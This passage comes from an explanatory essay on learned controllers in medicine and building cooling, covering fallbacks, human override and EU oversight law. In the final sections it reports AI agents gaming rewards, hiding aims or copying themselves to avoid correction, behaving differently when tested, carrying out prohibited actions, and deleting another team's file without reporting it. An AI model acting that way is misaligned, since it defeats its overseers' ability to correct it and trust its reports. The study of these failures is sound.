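| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

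Festor and colleagues report a total of 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors, about 2.2% of the 984,269 decision points. The original policy recommended 20,079 hazardous decisions. It did better than doctors on three of the hazards, and there was no significant difference on the third hazard in the table. The doctors' figures for the separate hazards add up to exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Overlap between the first and third hazards could explain at most 356 of the extra 1,000, so the comparison may contain a small error.

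The designers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they chose by trial and error. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often and made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors.

The penalty left most of the hazardous recommendations in place. Each of the four hazards is a combination of current readings and a dose, so a program could block all of them with action constraints, as BCOOLER did with forbidden settings. The penalty may have worked so poorly because the policy gives the same advice to every patient in a state, and a state can include patients on both sides of a blood-pressure threshold. A check on each patient's actual readings would avoid this problem.

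However, blocking every case might not be right. Doctors were more likely to leave low pressure untreated when patients were otherwise fairly well, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some of these decisions were deliberate. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. The count therefore measures departures from a reasonable rule, not all of which are mistakes.

Festor and colleagues also used the records to estimate the policies' values, and got 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival is worth 100 and death −100, as in Gottesman and colleagues' version of the problem, 99.5 means that almost nobody dies and 0 means that half the patients do. But only 21% of Gottesman and colleagues' patients, who came from the same database, died. The hazard counts are much better evidence about the policy's safety than these values are.

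### When to start a second drug

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), addresses a narrower question. Each hour, its policy decides only whether to start a second drug, vasopressin, in patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained the policy on the records of 3,608 patients in California and tested it on those of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

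The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting the drug earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Patients whose treatment matched the policy had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the odds ratio first has to be converted to an approximate risk ratio:

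RR = √(1 ÷ 0.81) = 1.11

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + 0.35 = 1.46

A hidden factor could account for the result if it made both agreement with the policy and survival 1.46 times as likely. The same calculation gives 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, 0.91. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, either of which could plausibly have an effect of that size. Decisions to provide only comfort care could also contribute to the result, because doctors would not add vasopressin for these patients and most of them would die.

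The study passed two checks designed to expose confounding. In one, agreement with the policy had no significant association with whether a death fell in an odd or even time block, which no treatment should affect. But the odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so this check could have missed a moderate bias. The main result was also no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, discounted later rewards more heavily, or gave every part of the reward equal weight.

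The reward covers more than survival. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, note that the policy loses 20 points for a death but gains 1 point when the norepinephrine dose falls, so twenty such reductions would cancel out a death. Vasopressin is known to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so the reward favours the drug even if it saves no lives. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that the smaller rewards can't outweigh.

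They also think the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison were too weak. One started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although guidelines note that some doctors start it at 0.25 to 0.5. In randomized trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by about 5%, though the interval includes no effect. Those trials didn't test the policy's timing, so they don't rule out a larger benefit from starting earlier.

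OVISS gives doctors a specific idea to test, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say randomized trials must come before use at the bedside. If 40% of patients died under usual care and the policy really reduced their odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 35%. A trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. OVISS had far more patients than that, but their treatment was not assigned at random, as it would be in a trial.

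### Is "reward gaming" the right name?

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, describe the AI Clinician's faults as "reward gaming". They argue that a learner with a single reward at the end will exploit any shortcut in the data, including quirks in how hospitals recorded it. They work for Altitude, a company that proposes using reinforcement learning for long-term illness.

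The problems with the AI Clinician are model error and misleading evaluation, rather than metric gaming as engineers face it in a working plant. The system never treated a patient, so it could not raise its measured score, which was survival after 90 days. Survival is also very close to what doctors and patients want. Critics doubt the estimate of how many patients would survive, which suffers from confounding, poorly defined states and too few matching histories.

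Nobody intends to game the evaluation, but the term fits in a looser sense because training favours actions whose value the records overstate. Researchers can add to the problem by training many policies and keeping the one with the highest estimated value.

The name matters because it suggests a remedy. Singh and colleagues recommend frequent intermediate rewards tied to how a treatment works. These could make estimates less erratic, since Gottesman and colleagues identify reliance on a single late outcome as one of the two main reasons that evaluation fails for sepsis. But they would not remove confounding, and in the stroke study an intermediate reward made the doubtful benefit look more convincing. They could also allow real gaming, as OVISS's points for lower norepinephrine doses might.

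### A learned insulin policy tested on patients

Singh and colleagues argue more persuasively that long-term conditions suit reinforcement learning better than sepsis does. Treating a diabetic patient involves many similar decisions, and a blood test shows the effect of each insulin dose within hours, so doctors can correct a poor dose before it does lasting harm.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the three prospective studies in Frost and colleagues' review. The researchers trained an insulin treatment policy on hospital records, using a model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin. They tested the policy in simulation, then against doctors' choices, and then in a trial with 16 hospital patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

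The trial had no comparison group. Glucose often falls when patients enter hospital and receive regular meals and close attention, so some of the improvement might have happened under any competent treatment. With only 16 patients, the trial could also easily have missed a rare but dangerous error. But the researchers measured what happened to patients who received the policy's doses, which no study of a learned sepsis policy described here has done. A randomized comparison with ordinary dosing would be practical, because glucose readings can show a difference within days and with far fewer patients than a survival trial would need.

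## Fallback controllers and human override

Researchers evaluate a policy on past records to find faults before deployment, but some faults appear only once the policy is running. Fallbacks and overrides limit the harm from these faults. A fallback is an automatic return to the incumbent controller, and an override is a person's decision to reject an action or switch off the learned controller.

A constraint applies before the program acts. BCOOLER's filter removes settings expected to make the supply water warmer than 45°F, and the fallback acts only if the water still exceeds that limit by more than a set tolerance. An operator can override BCOOLER even when every reading is within its limit, for example because a pump sounds wrong. A doctor who rejects a recommended dose also acts before the patient receives it, but relies on judgement rather than a written rule.

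### What a fallback needs

A fallback helps only if the incumbent controller is good enough to take over and the switch happens early enough. The timing condition is:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time until serious harm

In a chiller plant, a fallback controller usually has time to correct a fault before it causes serious harm. Suppose the supply water starts at 45°F and warms by 0.2°F a minute, and the plant returns to its conventional controller when the water is 2°F too warm. The water reaches 47°F after ten minutes, and a program that takes readings every five minutes may detect this up to five minutes later. If the conventional controller then needs half an hour to cool the water again, the building has warm water for about 45 minutes, which is unpleasant but rarely dangerous.

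Switching from the learned controller back to the existing one is almost instant, but the existing controller has to start from whatever state the plant was left in. For example, a chiller that has just stopped may have to stay off for up to two hours.

The incumbent controller doesn't guarantee that the plant will stay within its limits. At BCOOLER's sites, it broke them about as often as BCOOLER did. The reason to trust it is its long record of running the plant, but that record can go out of date. In the BCOOLER trials, the incumbent ran every other day, so engineers knew it still worked. After several years of learned control, the old rules may not suit new pumps or worn chillers. At the distillation column in Yokkaichi, people used to adjust the valves by hand, so going back to the old method requires operators who can still do that after four years of automatic control.

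Meta's advertising platform has a very good fallback because its bidding formula was already well tuned, and engineers can restore the old settings quickly. They can't recover money a bad policy has already spent, so detecting a bad policy early matters most. Meta's one-week test measured the difference between two sets of settings to within about 0.125 percentage points. If that error shrinks with the square root of the testing time, a 1% loss would become clear in about three hours on the same traffic, while a 0.17% loss would take about four days. Both estimates assume that some traffic stays on the old settings for comparison, as it did for two months at Pinterest.

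Some faults improve the score, so they would never trigger a fallback. Examples are a master thermometer that drifts low and a bidder's shift toward loyal customers.

Fallback is hardest to arrange for a patient in shock. The system would fall back to the doctors' usual treatment, which varies widely, and the doctor taking over may be with another patient and need time to catch up. A monitor shows a fall in blood pressure at once, but the AI Clinician, a learned policy for treating sepsis, worked in four-hour steps. Stopping a vasopressor takes effect within minutes, but excess fluid stays in the body much longer. Other harm is hard to detect at all, because one patient's death is little evidence that a particular dose was wrong. Having a doctor check each dose beforehand therefore makes more sense than relying on an automatic fallback.

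### Leaving and resuming learned control

At BCOOLER's sites, the incumbent controller ran by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch in the building management system. Control returned to the incumbent automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerance, or if it produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. DeepMind or Trane could also override BCOOLER manually, after which only someone at Trane could turn it back on by flipping the switch again.

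Luo and colleagues don't make clear whether a person also had to approve BCOOLER's return after an automatic exit, but there is a good reason to require approval. Suppose BCOOLER lets the water get too warm because of a bad forecast. The incumbent controller cools the water, and every reading returns to normal. If BCOOLER then restarted automatically, it could make the same mistake again. Requiring a person to restart it gives someone a chance to look for the cause first.

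*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google cooling system whose operators can leave AI control at any time. The system then returns to its on-site rules without interruption. This override is one of eight safety mechanisms. Operators also set the learned controller's operating limits, so they can restrict it without switching it off.

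Neither Google nor BCOOLER's developers have said how often control returned to the old rules. That number would show how much of the safety record depended on the fallback. If BCOOLER tended to hand back control in difficult hours, and the analysis counted those hours toward the old rules' results, the reported savings would be too high. Comparing hours with similar weather and load would remove only part of this bias.

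### Why Google stopped asking operators to approve each action

Google's operators learned some useful practices from the first system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But Gasparik and colleagues report that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

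The workload explains the request. During the pilot, operators checked for new settings about every 15 minutes, or about 96 times a day. The later system acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who had to approve every action at that rate would have little time for anything else and would probably stop examining each one closely.

Under the advice system, an operator who missed a recommendation wasted a little energy, but under direct control an action takes effect unless something stops it, so a mistake the operator misses reaches the equipment. Google therefore relied more on automatic checks. Operators now had to notice when something was wrong with the plant as a whole, which people tend to do badly when problems are rare.

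### How doctors respond to unsafe advice

In sepsis treatment, a doctor would decide whether to follow each recommendation, so safety depends partly on whether doctors recognize bad advice. The Imperial College London group that developed the AI Clinician has tested this with simulated patients.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six patients each in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended doses.

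The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but the doctors believed they came from an AI system. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose in a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
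| Number of trials | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the recommended doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose | 80 ml per hour | 40 ml per hour |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose, in micrograms per kg per minute | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's summary compares 92% rejection of unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes doctors who asked for another opinion without rejecting the advice. Including such doctors would raise the figure for safe advice to between 36% and 65%, depending on how many doctors both rejected the advice and asked for another opinion. Still, doctors neither rejected the advice nor asked for another opinion for only about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

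Unsafe advice moved vasopressor doses much further than safe advice did, partly because it was further from what the doctors had first chosen. The doctors most influenced by it tended to ask for another opinion. Junior doctors asked in 70% of trials and senior doctors in 28%, so this safeguard depends heavily on having a senior colleague available. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some of these tools only with that support.

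Colleagues can also persuade a person not to override the controller. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation and then agreed to let it go ahead.

The 83% rejection rate is probably higher than a hospital could expect, because the unsafe doses were extreme, a third of all recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors had no other patients waiting. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. In an earlier experiment with 50 general practitioners, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

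The task also left out a safeguard that hospitals normally have. Intensive-care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it, much as a chiller's control loop follows a setpoint. A policy that recommended targets would let the nurse correct a poor dose within minutes, whereas one that recommends doses for the next one or four hours makes less use of that correction.

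### Explanations did not help doctors spot bad advice

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that the user can see when the reasoning is wrong. In the simulated hospital room, the screen showed four kinds:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- the five measurements that had contributed most to the recommendation
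- the three past cases that had influenced the system most in training

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 doctors looked. They were almost certainly the half of the 38 doctors whose eye-tracking equipment worked, so the paper doesn't provide a second, independent rejection rate. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended doses. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

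The doctors also did not look significantly more at the monitor or the chart after seeing unsafe advice. They seem to have recognized bad doses by comparing them with what they already knew about the patient. This is reassuring for extreme doses, but doctors may not immediately recognize a dose that is only moderately wrong.

The experiment was not a fair test of good explanations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Explanations that changed with the advice might have revealed more. The doctors rated the explanations as fairly useful, 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their rating of each kind of explanation was unrelated to how much they looked at it.

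An earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues used real recommendations from the AI Clinician. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors worked through 16 patient cases each, the first four for practice. For some cases, they saw only the patient's records. For others, they also saw the doses that doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the typical patient in the same group.

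Doctors who saw the recommendation chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from those chosen by doctors who saw only the records. With the explanation added, the difference was 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor dose differed by 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute in both cases. The recommendation therefore affected treatment, but the explanation had no measurable further effect. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The experiment did not separate safe recommendations from unsafe ones, so it can't show how often doctors would reject bad advice.

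Explanations could make an override less reliable. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment in which advice influenced non-doctors more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. People may treat an explanation as a sign that someone has checked the advice.

### When the policy disagrees with the expert

A policy can only improve on doctors' treatment decisions if it sometimes disagrees with them, and some of its unusual recommendations will be mistakes. Its advice may lead to better results on average, but a doctor can't tell whether a single surprising recommendation is an improvement or an error. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

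The rates from their experiment give a rough idea of how many safe recommendations doctors would stop along with the unsafe ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are unsafe, which is about the share of hazardous recommendations in the original AI Clinician's advice. If doctors behave as they did in the simulation, they stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and 284 of the 980 safe ones, or about 17 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. The override is worthwhile if preventing one unsafe dose does more good than following 17 safe recommendations.

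For sepsis, that condition is currently easy to meet, because an extreme dose can kill and no trial has shown that following the AI Clinician's safe recommendations helps patients. If a trial did show a large benefit, the 284 rejected recommendations would be a serious loss. Doctors might also reject more than 29% of the recommendations that matter most, because the safe advice in the experiment was fairly conventional, and a better but unfamiliar treatment could look like a mistake.

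In a cooling plant, operators who doubt a controller's action can usually test it by trying it. Operators at Google and at the Yokkaichi distillation column accepted actions that looked wrong or strange to them, with good results. Overriding every surprising action would have lost some of the benefit. The operators could wait to see what happened because the instruments would soon show a problem and other safeguards were in place.

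A doctor can't experiment on a patient in shock in the same way. A randomized trial is a better way to find out whether a policy's unusual recommendations help on average, and action constraints can block doses that are dangerous for nearly everyone. The doctor is left to catch problems that trials and constraints don't address, such as a faulty blood-pressure reading or a fact about the patient that isn't in the records. In these cases, the doctor has information that the policy lacks, so a disagreement is a much better reason to override it.

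### What EU law requires

The current text of *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, monitor them, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch.

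As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain safety functions in infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by existing product-safety laws.

A system that recommends sepsis treatment would probably count as a high-risk medical device, so the 2028 date would apply. Lawmakers considered taking medical devices out of most of the Act but decided in May 2026 to keep them fully within it, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences* by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. That could still change, because a separate Commission proposal described by another law firm, Taylor Wessing, would make the medical device rules the main framework.

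It is less clear whether cooling controllers are high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the 2026 regulation, a system meant only to optimize performance has no safety function, so a controller that saves energy in an office building would probably not be high-risk. But the definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which might cover some data-center cooling. The European Commission's draft guidelines give a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as a more obvious example of a safety component.

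A stop button may not be enough to meet the requirement to stop in a safe state. When an operator stops BCOOLER, the old control rules keep the building cool. If a machine were giving a vasopressor to a patient in shock, stopping the drug could be fatal, so a nurse or doctor would have to be ready to take over dosing.

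## Whether the record shows that real-world measurements are safe rewards

A cooling controller rewarded for saving electricity does one narrow job. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed training much more general AI agents in a similar way, by rewarding them according to what happens after they act. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often by using other software.

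### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton contrast two ways to reward an AI system. An expert can judge its answer before anyone acts on it, for example by reading a cake recipe, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on the result a grounded reward, and they prefer it because experts can't reward good ideas they fail to recognize. Their examples of possible signals include exam results, profit, heart rate and energy consumption.

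A single measurement rarely captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine several. In a simple version, an agent asked to improve someone's fitness might have this reward:

reward = *w*₁ × sleep + *w*₂ × steps

The agent learns to raise the total, while a separate learning process adjusts the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ to raise the user's satisfaction. If the agent keeps the user walking late into the night and the user reports exhaustion, the program lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep.

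In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton respond to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They expect signs of human concern to change the reward before that happens. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

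Engineers already use a manual version of this idea. Rawat describes Horizon, a Facebook platform that trained a policy to decide which notifications to send. Horizon recorded several measurements for each decision. People supplied the weights for combining them at training time, so a team could change the reward without collecting new records. In Silver and Sutton's version, the weights would depend on feedback from a user whom the agent can influence.

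Silver and Sutton also expect learning agents to cope better with change, for instance by working around broken hardware. BCOOLER arguably did this when it set a chiller to 47°F because two thermometers disagreed, but whether that helped depends on which thermometer was wrong.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on giving future reinforcement learning agents safe goals, thinks the proposal would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes describes how a capable agent might game such rewards. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker to record more steps, or bribe the examiner to raise a Spanish exam result. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to praise it.

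Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help. A program might be able to combine 100 measurements in any proportions, but if every combination would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible, a better way of choosing among them makes no difference.

Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix a bad reward today by switching the system off, changing something and trying again. The tokamak researchers did much the same when they removed the coils they didn't want their controller to use. But Byrnes expects this method to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee being switched off. It might then hide its aims or copy itself elsewhere before anyone corrects the reward.

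Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour might reduce the danger, because the agent would have little reason to gather power for years. Byrnes points out that this also gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Byrnes's claim that every combination of measurements is dangerous depends on what the agent can do. Minimizing electricity use would be a terrible goal for an agent that could shut down the whole building. BCOOLER had nearly that goal, but it could choose only twelve settings, within limits that people had set. Byrnes is writing about agents with far more freedom, so BCOOLER doesn't refute him. It does show that judging a reward's safety requires knowing which actions the agent can take.

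In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes replied that he expected companies to correct the dishonesty of models such as OpenAI's o3 without new ideas. His warning concerned future systems that learn almost everything through reinforcement learning. Another reader expected fixes to work in every case that developers test but fail in more extreme ones. Later that year, Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that gaming would return as a serious problem in those systems because programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language.

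Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026). He told WIRED in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026) that developing agents inside simulations would let researchers see how the agents treat others, including less intelligent beings. Simulation addresses only part of Byrnes's objection. It lets researchers observe dangerous behaviour without suffering the consequences, but an agent that recognizes a simulation could behave well there and differently elsewhere.

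### An argument from deployed controllers

Silver and Sutton don't use deployed controllers as evidence that measured rewards are safe. They mention data-center cooling once, in a list of tasks that reinforcement learning had mastered in simulators with a clear reward, and they cite Google's 2016 account, although that system learned from real sensor records. A supporter of their proposal could still argue from the deployment record:

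1. Deployed controllers optimized measured quantities in the real world.
2. Published accounts report little serious gaming.
3. If serious gaming had been common, developers would have reported more of it.
4. Future agents will resemble these controllers in the ways that matter for safety.
5. Measured quantities are therefore safe rewards for future agents.

Premise 1 is true of fewer systems than it seems. Meta's fan controller, Loon's balloon policy and Yokogawa's distillation controller trained on simulated measurements, so they could not learn the faults of a real meter. BCOOLER is a better test because it retrained every day on real readings. Meta's and Pinterest's advertising bidders also learned from real results.

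Premise 2 holds for industrial plants and buildings, where the 47°F setpoint comes closest to gaming in a live system. It is more doubtful in advertising, where bidders can earn credit for sales that their ads didn't cause.

### How much silence proves

Premise 3 depends on how likely engineers are to notice gaming and then to publish it. If each deployment is independent, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

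(1 − *g* × *d* × *p*)ⁿ

where *g* is the chance that a controller games its reward, *d* the chance that someone notices, *p* the chance that they publish it, and *n* the number of deployments. The table uses invented figures and assumes that 30% of controllers game their rewards.

| Independent deployments | Chance someone notices | Chance they publish it | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
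| 20 | 90% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 79% |

If no controller gamed its reward, the chance of no reports would be 100%. In the first row, the absence of reports is about 260 times as likely without gaming as with it, which makes it very strong evidence against gaming. In the last row, the ratio is only about 1.3.

The real record is probably closer to the lower rows, because its deployments are not fully independent. Google's cooling plants and BCOOLER used similar algorithms from overlapping groups of researchers, and Yokogawa's two plants used the same algorithm. A weakness that one team overlooked could be present at every site where that team worked.

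Some gaming would also be hard to notice, such as a controller's response to a slowly drifting thermometer. Researchers who study AI agents have the same difficulty, even though they can read full transcripts of what the agents did. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, searched such transcripts with an automated monitor and tested the monitor against cases of cheating that people had found. AISI still describes the rates of cheating it reports as lower bounds.

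*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) gets around this problem by building known loopholes into coding tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Engineers could adapt this method to a cooling controller by training a copy in a simulator whose main thermometer reads 2°F low. If the copy makes the simulated water too warm, the engineers know it will exploit this kind of fault and can check whether their alarms catch it.

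Publication is even less certain. Most plant results come from companies that built, sold or bought the controllers. A vendor that discovers a false saving has a commercial reason to correct it quietly, and its customer may not want to admit that it believed the figure. Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare and that few are adequately documented.

Alibaba's system for restocking warehouses shows how selective reporting can affect even a well-documented case. In 2024, Alibaba piloted the system on a tenth of its international products, which Rawat describes as cherry-picked. Stock spent an average of 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse, and the share of days on which products were out of stock fell by 0.83 percentage points. When Alibaba extended the system to all its products in 2025, stock spent only one or two fewer days in the warehouse, and shortages did not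 change. The company estimated the later figures by simulating its old policy, so the two results are not strictly comparable. It also withheld details of the system as confidential, and Rawat warns against treating its figures as independently audited.

Researchers have some reason to publish failures. Luo and colleagues described many of BCOOLER's faults, and collections of surprising results like Dharna and colleagues' exist because scientists enjoy telling such stories. But Dharna and colleagues got the tokamak case from an interview, which suggests that other teams may have seen cases they never shared.

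General AI agents have millions of users who can complain in public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts, of which an automated classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking, another name for metric gaming. Nobody has verified the reports, and the total doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out tasks that went well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from the organization's own tests of models. People in a building cooled by BCOOLER might have noticed that the air was warm, but they could not have filed a similar report because they had no access to the controller's settings or sensor readings.

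The lack of reported accidents is better evidence about disasters than about smaller problems. If a controller had overheated a data center or ruined a batch of chemicals, customers and insurers would probably have found out, and the accident would have been hard to keep secret. Serious accidents have therefore probably been rare.

Even a complete and accurate record would not settle the dispute with Byrnes. He expects reinforcement learning to produce impressive demonstrations and growing profits for a long time, whether or not anyone solves the problem he describes. Good results from today's controllers therefore fit both his view and Silver and Sutton's. They disagree about what happens when agents become much more capable.

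### How far general agents resemble a plant controller

Silver and Sutton themselves give a reason to doubt premise 4. They write that earlier reinforcement learning agents did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They count data-center cooling among the closed problems.

| | Deployed controllers | General agents |
|---|---|---|
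| Available actions | Twelve settings for BCOOLER, nine possible adjustments a day for Pinterest's learner | Running code, operating a computer, controlling laboratory equipment |
| Planning horizon | 15 minutes for BCOOLER, 90 days for a hotel chain's discount policy | Months or years in Silver and Sutton's proposal |
| Access to the measurement | Only through the process being measured | Sometimes direct, through files, tests or the people who give feedback |
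| Understanding of being measured | None | Can read the rules and reason about them |

The range of actions probably matters most. The hotel policy in Rawat's survey planned over a 90-day booking period, which is long for a controller, but it could choose only an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%. A conventional program then divided the rooms between types of customer. A policy limited to those three discounts has little scope for scheming, even over a long horizon.

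How an agent can game a measurement depends partly on its control over the sensors. BCOOLER could benefit from a faulty thermometer but had no command that could cause the fault. An agent with the same reward that managed the same building and could also schedule maintenance might learn that energy use falls after certain sensors go uncalibrated, and postpone their calibration.

Tests are also less informative when the program understands that people are testing it. BCOOLER's networks contained nothing that represented an engineer or a trial. Language models can discuss the rules of a test while breaking them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the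 rules but made exceptions for itself.

### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 AI models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within the same month. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

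Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than metric gaming, to include both tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free the space, so this case resembles the tokamak controller's use of the wrong coils.

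A plant manager can't use these figures to estimate how often a cooling controller will game its reward. The agents are language models working on computer tasks in scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to measure cheating. Most of the available shortcuts, such as altering the scoring program, have no equivalent among BCOOLER's twelve settings. The manager also can't conclude from the 0.8% rate that GPT-6.2 Astra would run a chiller plant safely, or from the 62.8% rate that most learned controllers cheat.

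The rates also depend on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six advanced models. When agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

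The figures show that systems with more freedom than a plant controller often use it to cheat, and that the amount of cheating varies greatly between models of about the same age. The resemblance in premise 4 therefore needs evidence for each new kind of agent. The low rates at the top of the ranking fit Byrnes's expectation that developers can reduce cheating in today's language models, but they are weak evidence about the future systems he fears, which would learn differently.

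*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. Such cheating is stronger evidence of larger problems than a controller's good behavior is of safety. An agent that cheats on a small task has shown that it can and will cheat, but a controller that never tampered with its meter may have had no way to do so.

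### What ordinary engineering can contain

Nearly all the rewards in the record were imperfect, but several systems worked well anyway. This is better evidence that controllers can succeed despite imperfect rewards than that measured rewards are safe. BCOOLER's reward left out the fans elsewhere in the building. Facebook's notification policy was rewarded for users' activity, which could have led it to send too many notifications. Its engineers included a penalty for each notification, and a separate PID controller kept the total close to the old system's. The policy could therefore change who received notifications and when, but it had little power to increase the total.

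In these cases, engineers didn't need a perfect reward because other parts of the system limited what the learner could do with it. Their success should carry over to a more general agent if four conditions hold:

- Software that the agent can't change enforces the limits on its actions.
- Any harm develops slowly enough for people or a fallback to stop it, and they can repair the damage.
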